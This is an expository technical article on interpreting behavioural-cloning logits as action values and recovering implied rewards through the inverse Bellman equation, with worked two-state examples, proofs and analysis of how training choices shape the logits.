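# Reading behavioural cloning logits as Q-values, and when the implied reward can be recovered

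## Background: copying an expert by classification, and acting on action values

Behavioural cloning teaches a machine a task from examples. An expert, either a person or another program, performs the task while someone records each situation and the action the expert took in it. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the action from the situation, and the machine acts on the predictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) lists autonomous driving, video games and traffic control among the applications. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example responses, as behaviour cloning.

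In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each step of the task, and the algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Cloning uses no such goal, but both methods often produce a program that assigns a number to every available action and takes the action with the highest number. In a reinforcement learner, the number estimates future reward, while in a cloned policy it is only a score that training has raised for the actions the expert took and lowered for the others. Because both programs choose by the same rule, one can treat the cloned policy's scores as estimates of future reward and work out which reward would have produced them. It is harder to determine how closely that reward resembles the expert's own.

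### Decision processes and action values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition law P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

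The optimal action value, or Q-value, Q*(s,a) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* appears on both sides of this equation, but for γ below 1 there is exactly one solution. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the standard result that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q*. Such a policy is called greedy. An agent that knows Q* can follow it without planning, by comparing only the actions in its current state, because Q* already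 includes future rewards.

A deterministic world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, shows how action values are calculated. Staying keeps the agent in its current state, and moving takes it to the other. The discount factor is 0.9, and for now the reward is 1 for every step the agent begins in B and 0 for every step it begins in A. An agent that always stays in B collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10, so Q*(B,stay) = 10. Moving from A earns nothing immediately but puts the agent in B one step later, so Q*(A,move) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A delays that move by one step, so Q*(A,stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving from B earns 1 and puts the agent in A, so Q*(B,move) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The greedy policy is to move in A and stay in B.

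### Copying by classification

Someone who clones an expert in this world has the states and the actions but no reward. The task becomes multi-class classification, in which the state is the input and the expert's action is the label to predict. Many classifiers solve it through a score function q(s,a), which gives every action a number in every state. In a neural network that number is the logit. It can take any real value, and the softmax function turns the logits of one state into probabilities:

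π(a|s) = exp q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp q(s,a′)

Training adjusts the logits to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of state and expert action. The loss is small when the classifier gives high probability to the expert's actions. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the same loss for supervised fine-tuning, with the query as the state and the complete reference response as the action.

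Now let a classifier, after training on somebody's behaviour in the two-state world, have these logits:

| State | Action | Next state | Logit q(s,a) | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.119 |
| A | move | B | 2 | 0.881 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | move | A | 0 | 0.269 |

In state A, the exponentials of the logits are 1 for staying and about 7.39 for moving, so the probability of moving is 7.39 divided by 8.39, or about 0.881. A recorded move in A adds 0.127 to the sum of losses, while a recorded stay adds 2.127. The difference between these losses is 2, which equals the difference between the two logits.

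This classifier's greedy policy is again to move in A and stay in B. This is the optimal policy for an agent that earns 1 per step in B, although the four logits are very different from the action values 8.1, 9, 10 and 9.1.

A score function can also be trained with a large-margin method instead of softmax and cross-entropy. Piot and colleagues used one in 2014 that penalises the classifier whenever another action's score, plus a fixed margin, exceeds the score of the expert's action. These scores rank the actions but do not represent probabilities. Much of the early work on scores as action values used margins, so it relied only on the ranking. Arguments about logits can also use the probabilities, if the expert's behaviour varies enough to make them meaningful.

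### Inverse reinforcement learning

Cloning yields a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This problem has no unique answer. The usual sign of this, which Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) mention in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

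Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, give the usual reason for recovering the reward even though a classifier can copy the behaviour directly. A copied policy is fixed and cannot adapt when the dynamics of the task change, whereas the true reward describes the task in a way that may not depend on the dynamics. If the two buttons in the two-state world were swapped, so that "stay" carried the agent across and "move" left it in place, the clone would still press "move" in A and "stay" in B. It would end up in A and never leave. An agent that knew its goal was to spend time in B would learn to press the other buttons. However, recovering the reward does not by itself give a policy, which still has to be found by solving the decision process.

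### The same decision rule in two places

Written side by side, the rules of the classifier and of the value-based agent differ in one symbol:

classifier: π(s) ∈ argmax_a q(s,a)

value-based agent: π(s) ∈ argmax_a Q*(s,a)

By 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues had observed in print that a classifier's decision rule can be read as a greedy policy and its score function as an action-value function. Geist, Klein, Piot and their co-authors made the same comparison in *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* (2013). They based two algorithms on it. SCIRL builds the expert's expected future into the classifier's inputs, and CSI computes a reward from the scores of any trained classifier.

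In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) writes the two rules as neighbouring equations and concludes that a score function is the same type of object as an action-value function. He then warns that ordinary classification learns the score from the expert's immediate decisions and ignores how one state leads to another. In the two-state world, if the classifier keeps a separate logit for each state and action, retraining it on new data from B would leave the logits in A unchanged. The Bellman equation links action values across states, but ordinary classification does not impose this link on the scores. If B becomes less rewarding, for example, the value of moving there from A generally falls as well.

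Piot and colleagues (2014) connected classification scores to action values by choosing the reward to fit the scores. They argued that if the expert's action has the highest score in every state, then there is a reward for which the expert is optimal and the score function is exactly Q*. The inverse Bellman equation, which is the Bellman optimality equation solved for R, gives that reward. During training, they used this equation to add a penalty that favours scores whose reward is sparse, meaning zero in most places. This sparsity assumption makes training depend on the transitions, which plain classification ignores.

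Three years later, Piot, Geist and Pietquin made the relation a formal equivalence in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They redefined the two problems so that an explicit one-to-one operator, again the inverse Bellman equation, maps each solution of the imitation problem to a solution of the reward problem. The equivalence does not identify which of these reward solutions is the expert's actual reward.

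### Three claims about the logits

"The logits are Q-values" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that there is some reward for which the logits are the optimal action values. In the two-state world, this means we can choose R so that Q*(A,stay) = 0, Q*(A,move) = 2, Q*(B,stay) = 1 and Q*(B,move) = 0. The claim holds however the expert decides, and even if the classifier copied the expert badly, so we can learn little about the expert from it.

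A soft-value claim goes further and concerns the expert's own values. It assumes an expert who does not always take the best action but takes better actions more often. The standard model is an agent that earns, on top of the reward, a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its policy. The weight on the bonus is the temperature α, and a higher temperature makes the agent spread its choices more evenly. Its soft action value Q_soft(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, where the soft value of a state is

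V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

As α approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest action value in the state, and the ordinary Bellman equation returns. At positive temperature the expert takes action a with probability exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V(s))/α), which is the softmax of Q_soft/α. An agent of this kind is a Boltzmann expert. If a classifier reproduces its probabilities exactly, then

q(s,a) = Q_soft(s,a)/α + c(s)

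where c(s) is a per-state shift, a number that is the same for all actions in a state and therefore drops out of the softmax. With α = 1 in the two-state world, the expert's soft values for staying and moving in A could be 0 and 2, or 7 and 9. They could not be 0 and 3.

Papers differ on whether they mention the shift. *LC-ERD* (2026), which applies the argument to language models, sets out to prove that the logits are mathematically equivalent to the optimal action values of an entropy-seeking agent, and then computes a reward from them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) calibrates the state-dependent offset of its learned soft values before computing any reward, using absorbing states, which an agent never leaves and whose value is zero. Calibrating first is more careful, because a shift that leaves every choice probability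 unchanged can still change a reward computed from the values.

The strongest is the true-reward claim, that the logits reveal the reward the expert was optimising. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state and action shifts all values equally and changes no decision, so the true reward can be recovered only up to an additive constant. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) makes a claim of this strength. It models an expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of Q*, and concludes that one can recover the true reward in closed form if the recorded transitions really come from such an expert. The claim therefore depends on whether they do, and on whether the model of the expert is enough to determine c(s).

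A greedy policy alone does not determine the reward. An agent that earns 1 for each step it begins in B will move in A and stay in B. So will an agent that earns 1 only when it stays in B. The two rewards differ only for moving out of B, so they differ by more than a constant. The true-reward claim requires that such agents can be distinguished using the logits 0, 2, 1 and 0.

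## Why any set of logits is optimal for some reward

The weakest claim, that some reward makes the logits optimal action values, is a theorem that holds for any bounded logits. The proof uses the inverse Bellman equation, which turns any score function q into a reward:

R_q(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ q(s′,a′)

Anyone who knows the transition law and the discount factor can compute R_q from q by subtraction. It remains to prove that an agent that receives R_q and solves the decision process in the usual way will arrive at q.

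### The proof

For a reward R, the Bellman optimality operator T_R takes any table of action values Q and returns a new one:

(T_R Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

A fixed point is a table that the operator leaves unchanged. By the Bellman optimality equation, the optimal action values for R are a fixed point of T_R.

The logits q are a fixed point of the operator for R_q. R_q(s,a) is q(s,a) minus the discounted best score in the next state. Applying the operator to q adds that quantity back, which leaves q(s,a).

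T_R has only one fixed point when γ < 1, so the optimal action values cannot be a different one. To see this, take any two tables Q₁ and Q₂ and let d be the largest absolute difference between their entries. If we apply T_R to both and subtract, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times the average difference between the two tables' maxima in the next state. Those maxima differ by at most d. If b is the best action under Q₁, then Q₂ gives b a value at most d lower, so the maximum of Q₂ is at most d below that of Q₁. The same holds with the tables exchanged. The tables are therefore at most γd apart after one application, which makes T_R a contraction. If Q₁ and Q₂ are both fixed points, they stay d apart, so d ≤ γd and d must be 0.

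The fixed point is therefore unique, and since q and the optimal action values for R_q are both fixed points, they are equal. The classifier's greedy policy thus picks an action with the highest optimal value in every state, so it is optimal for R_q. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the same argument for continuous score functions, as a step in a proof about the stability of policies. The argument also works for soft action values, with the soft value V(s′) in place of the maximum.

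### The two-state world, backwards and forwards

With γ = 0.9, the logits from the two-state world give these rewards:

| State | Action | Logit | Best logit in the next state | Implied reward R_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 2 | 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 |
| A | move | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
| B | stay | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |
| B | move | 0 | 2 | 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 |

We can solve the problem forwards by starting with all action values at zero and applying the operator repeatedly. The first application returns the rewards. The second gives −0.81, 1.19, 0.19 and −0.81, and the third gives −0.729, 1.271, 0.271 and −0.729. From the second application on, all four values are below their logits by the same amount. This gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each application and is about 0.005 after 50.

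We can also check the limit by hand. Staying in B forever earns 0.1 per step, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Moving from A is worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Staying in A and moving from B are each worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0, so all four values equal the original logits.

R_q leads to the same greedy policy as the simpler reward, which gives 1 for every step begun in B, but R_q gives the most for leaving A and almost nothing for staying in B. The formula correctly recovers a reward from that reward's own action values. For example, given 8.1, 9, 10 and 9.1, the action values of the simpler reward, it returns exactly 0, 0, 1 and 1. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a classifier's logits are the action values of the expert's reward.

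### What the result depends on

The same logits imply different rewards in different environments. For instance, swapping the two buttons changes the implied rewards to −0.9 and 0.2 in A, and −0.8 and −0.9 in B. The clone now gets stuck in A, and the new reward makes that behaviour optimal. The logits alone therefore do not contain a description of the task that carries over to new dynamics. An analyst can get one only by combining the logits with a transition law, and the result depends on the law used.

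The implied reward also depends on the discount factor γ, which demonstrations don't include. At γ = 0, the implied reward equals the logits, and at γ = 0.5 it is −1, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Each of these rewards produces the same logits if the agent uses the matching discount factor.

The scores are always bounded when there are finitely many states and actions, but can be unbounded otherwise. For example, suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, the only action moves from state n to state n + 1, and state n has the score γ^(−n). These scores grow without limit, and the inverse Bellman equation gives a reward of zero everywhere. The optimal action values for that reward are all zero, so the scores are not optimal even though they satisfy the Bellman equation. Xu's assumptions exclude this case because a continuous function on a compact space is bounded.

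The theorem also assumes that the reward can take a separate value for every state-action pair. If the reward can depend only on the state, most logits have no matching reward. In the example, both actions in A would need to have the same reward, but the equation requires −1.8 for one and 1.1 for the other.

### An untrained network has an implied reward too

The proof does not use an expert, a data set or a training loss. When Piot and colleagues stated the result in 2014, they assumed that the expert's action has the highest score in every state. This assumption makes the expert's policy optimal for R_q, but R_q exists without it. If the classifier ranks another action first in some state, R_q still makes the classifier's greedy policy optimal.

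Suppose an untrained network gives staying and moving the logits 0.3 and −0.1 in A, and −0.2 and 0.4 in B. The implied rewards, in the same order, are 0.03 and −0.46 in A, and −0.56 and 0.13 in B. An agent with these rewards does best by staying in A and leaving B as soon as possible. This is the opposite of what the trained classifier does, but the proof applies to both networks.

Geist (2016) notes in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* that the inverse Bellman operator is a bijection from the set of all functions of state and action to itself. Every table of logits is therefore the table of optimal action values for exactly one reward, and every reward has exactly one such table. Even random numbers have an implied reward, so the existence of one is no evidence about the expert or about how well the logits copy the expert. That evidence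 has to come from how the logits were trained.

### Set-policies

Linking imitation learning to inverse reinforcement learning requires considering the expert again. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2017) makes the link using set-policies, a framework Geist had set out in his 2016 thesis. A set-policy assigns each state a non-empty set of actions, instead of a single action or a probability for each action. Any ordinary policy defines a set-policy consisting of the actions it takes with positive probability in each state. A reward also defines one, consisting of all the optimal actions in each state.

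A policy is optimal exactly when every action it ever takes is optimal, so only the set of actions it takes in each state matters, not how often it takes each one. "The expert is optimal for R" therefore means that, in every state, the set of actions the expert takes lies inside the set of optimal actions for R. Geist points out that this is too weak a goal for inverse reinforcement learning, because the zero reward satisfies it and an agent trained on that reward may do things that are bad under the true reward.

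He describes two stricter versions of the problem. Exact inverse reinforcement learning requires a reward whose optimal set equals the expert's, while the relaxed version requires only that the reward's optimal set lie inside the expert's. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, then under either version any action that is optimal for the recovered reward is one the expert takes, so it is also optimal for the true reward. In the two-state world, if the expert always moves in A and stays in B, both versions rule out the zero reward and allow R_q.

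A set-policy assigns each state a set of actions. The inverse Bellman operator maps the score functions whose highest-scoring actions in each state are exactly those in the set one-to-one onto the rewards for which exactly those actions are optimal. Finding such a score function is essentially multi-class classification, and finding such a reward is exact inverse reinforcement learning. One can therefore fit scores first and convert them to a reward, or search for a reward whose action values classify the expert's actions correctly.

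The correspondence leaves the true reward undetermined, and it also depends on the expert never taking a suboptimal action. A Boltzmann expert takes every action with positive probability, so its set contains all actions in every state. Only a reward that makes every action equally good would then satisfy the exact version, while any reward would satisfy the relaxed one. The useful information about such an expert is in the action probabilities, which the set-policy discards.

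### Small changes and near ties

Logits vary between training runs, and the implied reward varies with them. If no logit changes by more than ε, then q(s,a) and the highest q-value in each next state also change by at most ε, so the implied reward changes by at most (1+γ)ε, and this bound can be reached. With γ = 0.9, raising the logit for moving in A by 0.1 and lowering the one for staying in B by 0.1 increases the implied reward for moving in A from 1.1 to 1.29, a change of 1.9 × 0.1.

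Errors can grow more when going from rewards to action values than in the reverse direction. Xu restates the standard bound that a change of δ in the reward changes the optimal action values by at most δ/(1−γ). When γ = 0.9, this bound is 10δ, and adding 0.1 to every reward adds 1 to every action value.

The policy is less stable than either. Suppose the classifier's logits in B are 1 for staying and 0.999 for moving, while those in A remain 0 and 2. Raising the logit for moving from B by 0.002 changes no implied reward by more than 0.002, but the greedy agent now leaves B, returns from A and continues to alternate. Under the original implied reward, this lowers the value of starting in B only from 1 to about 0.995. If the expert's true reward was 1 for every step begun in B, however, the value falls from 10 to about 5.3. Under the implied reward, a near tie between logits means that the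 actions are nearly equally good, whether the expert was indifferent or the classifier had too little data from B.

Xu proves the general form of this instability. The proof starts from a reward under which at least two actions tie for best in some state. It adds a small amount ε to the action value of one tied action and uses the inverse Bellman equation to find the reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε, but it makes that action the only optimal one in the state. A rule that had selected another tied action must therefore switch, however small ε is. A rule that chooses uniformly at random among m tied actions also jumps, by (m−1)/m in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions.

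Xu shows that the policy varies continuously with the reward when every state has a unique optimal action and this remains true for all nearby rewards. In the original example, the smaller gap between the best and second-best logit is 1, in state B. By the bound on action values, an error below 0.05 in every reward moves each action value by less than 0.5, which is too little to change which action is best. An agent trained on an estimate of R_q this accurate will therefore recover the classifier's policy if it solves the problem exactly.

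Xu is interested in language models trained by reinforcement learning, where ties are common because several lines of reasoning can be equally valid. The theorem is about what happens to a policy when its reward changes, and it does not establish that cloned logits are often close to a tie. Xu also proves that rewarding the agent for entropy restores continuity but makes the policy more random.

### No discounting, and a fixed last step

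At γ = 1 the inverse Bellman equation still gives a reward, and q is still a fixed point, but the contraction argument no longer rules out other fixed points. The implied rewards in the two-state world become −2, 1, 0 and −2. The logits 0, 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the Bellman equation for these rewards, but so do the logits plus any constant, such as 7, 9, 8 and 7. Adding up the rewards gives actual action values of −1, 1, 0 and −1, because an agent that stays in B forever now earns nothing. The greedy policy is the same, but the logits are 1 higher than these values. In other undiscounted problems the infinite sum of rewards may not converge.

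If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, a reward determines the optimal Q-values uniquely even without discounting. Nothing follows the last action, so its value is its reward, and the earlier values can be computed backwards from there. Any given logits are therefore the optimal Q-values for the reward that equals the logits at the last step and is given by the inverse Bellman equation at every earlier step.

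The reward generally depends on time, even if the classifier uses the same logits at every step. In the example, the rewards are 0, 2, 1 and 0 at the last step, and −2, 1, 0 and −2 at each earlier step. Using the earlier-step reward at the last step too can change the behaviour. If the logit for staying in B were 5 instead of 1, the earlier-step reward in A would be −2 for staying and −3 for moving, so an agent given that reward at the last step would stay in A, although the classifier moves.

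*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the finite horizon with soft values and uses a reward that avoids this complication. The reward for each action is the temperature times the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking it. The soft value after the last step is zero, and because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, working backwards gives every earlier state a soft value of zero too. The paper calls such rewards myopic because the agent never has any future value to consider. At temperature 1, the myopic reward in state A is −2.127 for staying and −0.127 for moving, regardless of where the two buttons lead.

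## What cross-entropy training fixes in the logits, and what it leaves free

If the expert varies its actions and the data cover the states, cross-entropy training fixes the differences between the action logits in each state, but leaves free a constant added to all of them.

### The minimiser

Let π_E(a|s) be the probability with which the expert takes action a in state s, and let ρ(s) be the share of the data that comes from s. With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy loss of a classifier with softmax probabilities π is

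L(q) = −Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π_E(a|s) log π(a|s)

In each state, the sum over actions (with its minus sign) equals the entropy of the expert's choices plus Σ_a π_E(a|s) log(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)). This second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The classifier has no influence on the expert's entropy. If it is flexible enough to represent any table of logits, it therefore minimises the loss by matching the expert's probabilities in every state that the data contain. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula then gives

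q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + c(s)

where c(s) = log Σ_a′ exp q(s,a′) is the per-state shift. In the two-state world, the log-probabilities of staying and moving are −2.127 and −0.127 in A, and −0.313 and −1.313 in B. Adding 2.127 in A and 1.313 in B gives the logits 0, 2, 1 and 0, but any other pair of shifts would fit the data equally well.

The shift a classifier ends up with depends on where training began. The derivative of the loss with respect to q(s,a) is ρ(s)(π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)), and these derivatives sum to zero over the actions of a state. If the classifier keeps a separate logit for each state and action, gradient descent never changes the sum of a state's logits. Starting from zeros, it would finish with −1 and 1 in A and with 0.5 and −0.5 in B. In a network that shares weights between states, the shift can change during training, but the loss is the same for every shift. The shift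 matters because the inverse Bellman equation subtracts the value of the next state.

### Why a Boltzmann expert's logits are soft action values

The minimiser says nothing yet about rewards. The link comes from the Boltzmann expert, whose softmax policy Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive from its entropy bonus. In state s, such an agent chooses a probability m(a) for each action so as to maximise

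Σ_a m(a) [Q_soft(s,a) − α log m(a)]

The first part is the expected soft action value, and the second is the temperature α times the entropy of m. Define p(a) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V(s))/α), where V(s) is the soft value α log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α). These p(a) sum to 1, and substituting Q_soft(s,a) = V(s) + α log p(a) turns the objective into

V(s) − α Σ_a m(a) log(m(a)/p(a))

The sum is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the maximum is V(s), and the agent reaches it only by choosing m = p. The optimal policy is therefore the softmax of Q_soft/α, which gives every action a positive probability.

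A classifier that matches this policy therefore has logits equal to Q_soft/α up to the per-state shift, so the gap between two logits in the same state is the gap between their soft action values divided by the temperature α. Equivalently, the soft advantage Q_soft(s,a) − V(s) equals α log π_E(a|s). At temperature 1, the expert in the two-state world gives up 2 units of value by staying in A and 1 unit by moving from B. At temperature 5, the same logits would imply losses of 10 and 5. The logits don't determine whether the expert would rather be in A or in B at any temperature.

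A softmax policy can also come from an expert who always takes the action with the highest payoff. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes an older model from economics in which each payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards large values, the observer sees the same softmax policy and can use the same Bellman equation as for an expert who likes randomness.

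### The soft inverse Bellman equation

Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

r(s,a) = Q_soft(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds an imitation algorithm on this formula and shows that the formula matches each soft action-value function with exactly one reward. For the two-state world at temperature 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose the four logits equal the soft action values, with no shift. The soft values are then V(A) = log(1 + e²) = 2.127 and V(B) = log(1 + e) = 1.313.

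| State | Action | Logit | Soft value of next state | Soft implied reward | Hard implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 2.127 | −1.914 | −1.8 |
| A | move | 2 | 1.313 | 0.818 | 1.1 |
| B | stay | 1 | 1.313 | −0.182 | 0.1 |
| B | move | 0 | 2.127 | −1.914 | −1.8 |

The per-step reward for staying in B is slightly positive under the hard formula and slightly negative under the soft one, where the agent also receives an entropy bonus of 0.582 for each step it begins in B.

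The hard implied reward exceeds the soft one by at most γα log n, where n is the number of actions. This is because a sum of n positive numbers is between one and n times its largest term, so the sum of exponentials in V(s) makes V(s) exceed the largest action value by at most α log n. In the example, the bound on the reward gap is 0.624, and the actual gaps are 0.114 and 0.282. With 1,000 actions and the same temperature and discount factor, the bound is about 6.2, far more than any reward in the table.

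The full gap appears when all actions in the next state tie. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 0.1. Going left leads to a state with two equally good actions, and going right leads to a state with only one. All later rewards are zero, and the task ends after the second step. An ordinary optimal agent goes right. At temperature 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with an entropy bonus values left at 0.9 × log 2 = 0.624 and right at 0.1, so it goes left 63% of the time. The soft formula recovers the true rewards of 0 and 0.1 from these values. The hard formula gives 0.624 and 0.1 because it counts the value of having a choice later as part of the reward for going left.

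The right formula depends on the expert. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an expert Boltzmann-rational if its action probabilities are the softmax of the ordinary optimal action values, as in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*. They call the Boltzmann expert, which has an entropy bonus, a maximal causal entropy agent. A Boltzmann-rational expert at the fork would go right about 52% of the time, and the hard formula would be correct for it. A classifier trained on either expert gives only action probabilities, so the analyst has to choose the formula on other grounds.

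### An expert who never varies

Both models give every action a positive probability. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the other actions have probability zero and log-probability minus infinity. No finite logits reproduce these probabilities exactly, so cross-entropy has no finite minimiser.

Let the expert in the two-state world always move in A, and let d be the logit for moving minus the logit for staying. The loss in A is log(1 + e^(−d)), which falls towards zero as d grows and never reaches it. If both logits start at zero and gradient descent takes small steps, the gap satisfies

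d + e^d = 1 + 2t

where t is the step size times the number of steps times ρ(A). For t = 10, 100 and 1,000, the gap is 2.90, 5.28 and 7.60. Each tenfold increase in training adds about log 10, or 2.3.

If the expert also always stays in B and the two states supply equal data, the logits in both states are d/2 for the expert's action and −d/2 for the other. The hard implied reward is then 0.05d for the expert's action and −0.95d for the other, and both values keep growing in magnitude as training continues. If A supplies nine times as much data as B, the gap in A is larger by about log 9, or 2.2. The wrong action then appears to lose more in A than in B, although an expert who earns 1 for each step begun in B loses exactly 0.9 by taking the wrong action in either state.

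Real classifiers share weights between states, which also affects the gaps. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gives every recorded example's own label the highest logit. They proved that under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, like log t times a fixed direction, where t now counts the steps. For cross-entropy with several classes, this is the direction of the smallest weights, in total squared size, that keep the correct logit at least 1 above every other logit on every example. Equivalently, it makes the smallest gap, called the margin, as large as possible for weights of a given size. The weights approach this direction slowly, with the error shrinking roughly like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

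The ratios between gaps in different states therefore tend to a limit, but the limit depends on the features the classifier uses to describe the states. Suppose each state has two features, with values (1, 0.5) in one state and (1, 3) in another, and the expert chooses the same one of two actions in both. If the logit gap is a weighted sum of the features, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that keep both gaps at 1 or more are 0.8 and 0.4, which give gaps of 1 and 2. Someone who read the logits as action values would conclude that a mistake in the second state is twice as bad as one in the first, although the expert's behaviour contains no information about how bad either mistake is.

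### Optimisers and penalties

The ratio also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that for linear classifiers trained by cross-entropy with a decaying learning rate, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the squared size. With the two features above, both weights become 2/3 and the gaps become 1 and 2.67. The proof omits the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for stability. In experiments that included it, Adam first approached the same solution and then, after very long training, shifted towards the one that gradient descent finds.

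This rule holds only for some ways of running Adam. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam converges to gradient descent's solution when it processes one example per step. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed Adam on two-class problems, using all the data at each step. For deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, they showed that no single norm of the weights determines the outcome, and that the limiting direction can depend on the initial weights. They also found that the loss then falls exponentially, at a rate set almost entirely by β₂, which controls how long past gradients affect Adam's updates. The smallest logit gap therefore grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. At the common setting β₂ = 0.999, their formula implies that the gap grows by about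 0.5 per 1,000 steps.

A penalty on large weights makes the minimiser finite, but the size of the gaps then depends on the penalty strength the engineer chooses. If we add (λ/2) times the sum of squared logits to the loss in state A, the gap is 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001.

Label smoothing has a similar effect. It takes a small share ε of the target probability from the expert's action and spreads it equally over all n actions, so the expert's action has target 1 − ε + ε/n and every other action has target ε/n. For a deterministic expert, the logit gap is then log(1 + n(1−ε)/ε) in every state, which is 2.94 for two actions and ε = 0.1. With logits of 2.94 for the expert's action and 0 for the other, the soft implied reward in the two-state world is 0.25 for agreeing with the expert and −2.70 for disagreeing, in both A and B. This reward depends on which actions the expert took,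 and ε sets its scale.

Smoothing also distorts the logits of an expert whose actions do vary. With ε = 0.1, the gap of 2 in A shrinks to 1.68 and the gap of 1 in B to 0.89. Since the two gaps shrink by different proportions, changing the temperature cannot undo the distortion.

### Rare actions, overconfidence and unvisited states

A finite data set can look deterministic even when the expert is not. If a Boltzmann expert takes some action once in 1,000 visits to a state, 100 recorded visits will miss it about 90% of the time. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses gradient descent when each context (here, a state) appears with several of the possible labels (here, actions) but not all of them. If the model can fit the observed frequencies and separate observed labels from unobserved ones, the differences between the observed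 labels' logits converge to the logarithms of their frequency ratios, while the unobserved labels' logits fall without limit relative to them. If the expert took three actions 60, 40 and 0 times in a state, the gap between the first two logits would converge to log 1.5 = 0.405, and the third action's implied reward would fall without limit relative to the other two. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* avoids infinities by adding a small number to zero probabilities or by clipping their logarithms. The reward of an action the expert never took then depends on that number, whose logarithm is −6.9 for 0.001 and −13.8 for 0.000001.

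The probabilities can be wrong even for actions that do occur. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier by gradient descent without any penalty on the weights. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the cross-entropy loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They attribute the rise to the growing weights, which increase the loss on images that the network still gets wrong. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest errors would have meant choosing worse probabilities. It is natural to choose checkpoints this way in behavioural cloning, because the greedy policy depends only on which logit is highest, but the implied reward uses all of the logits.

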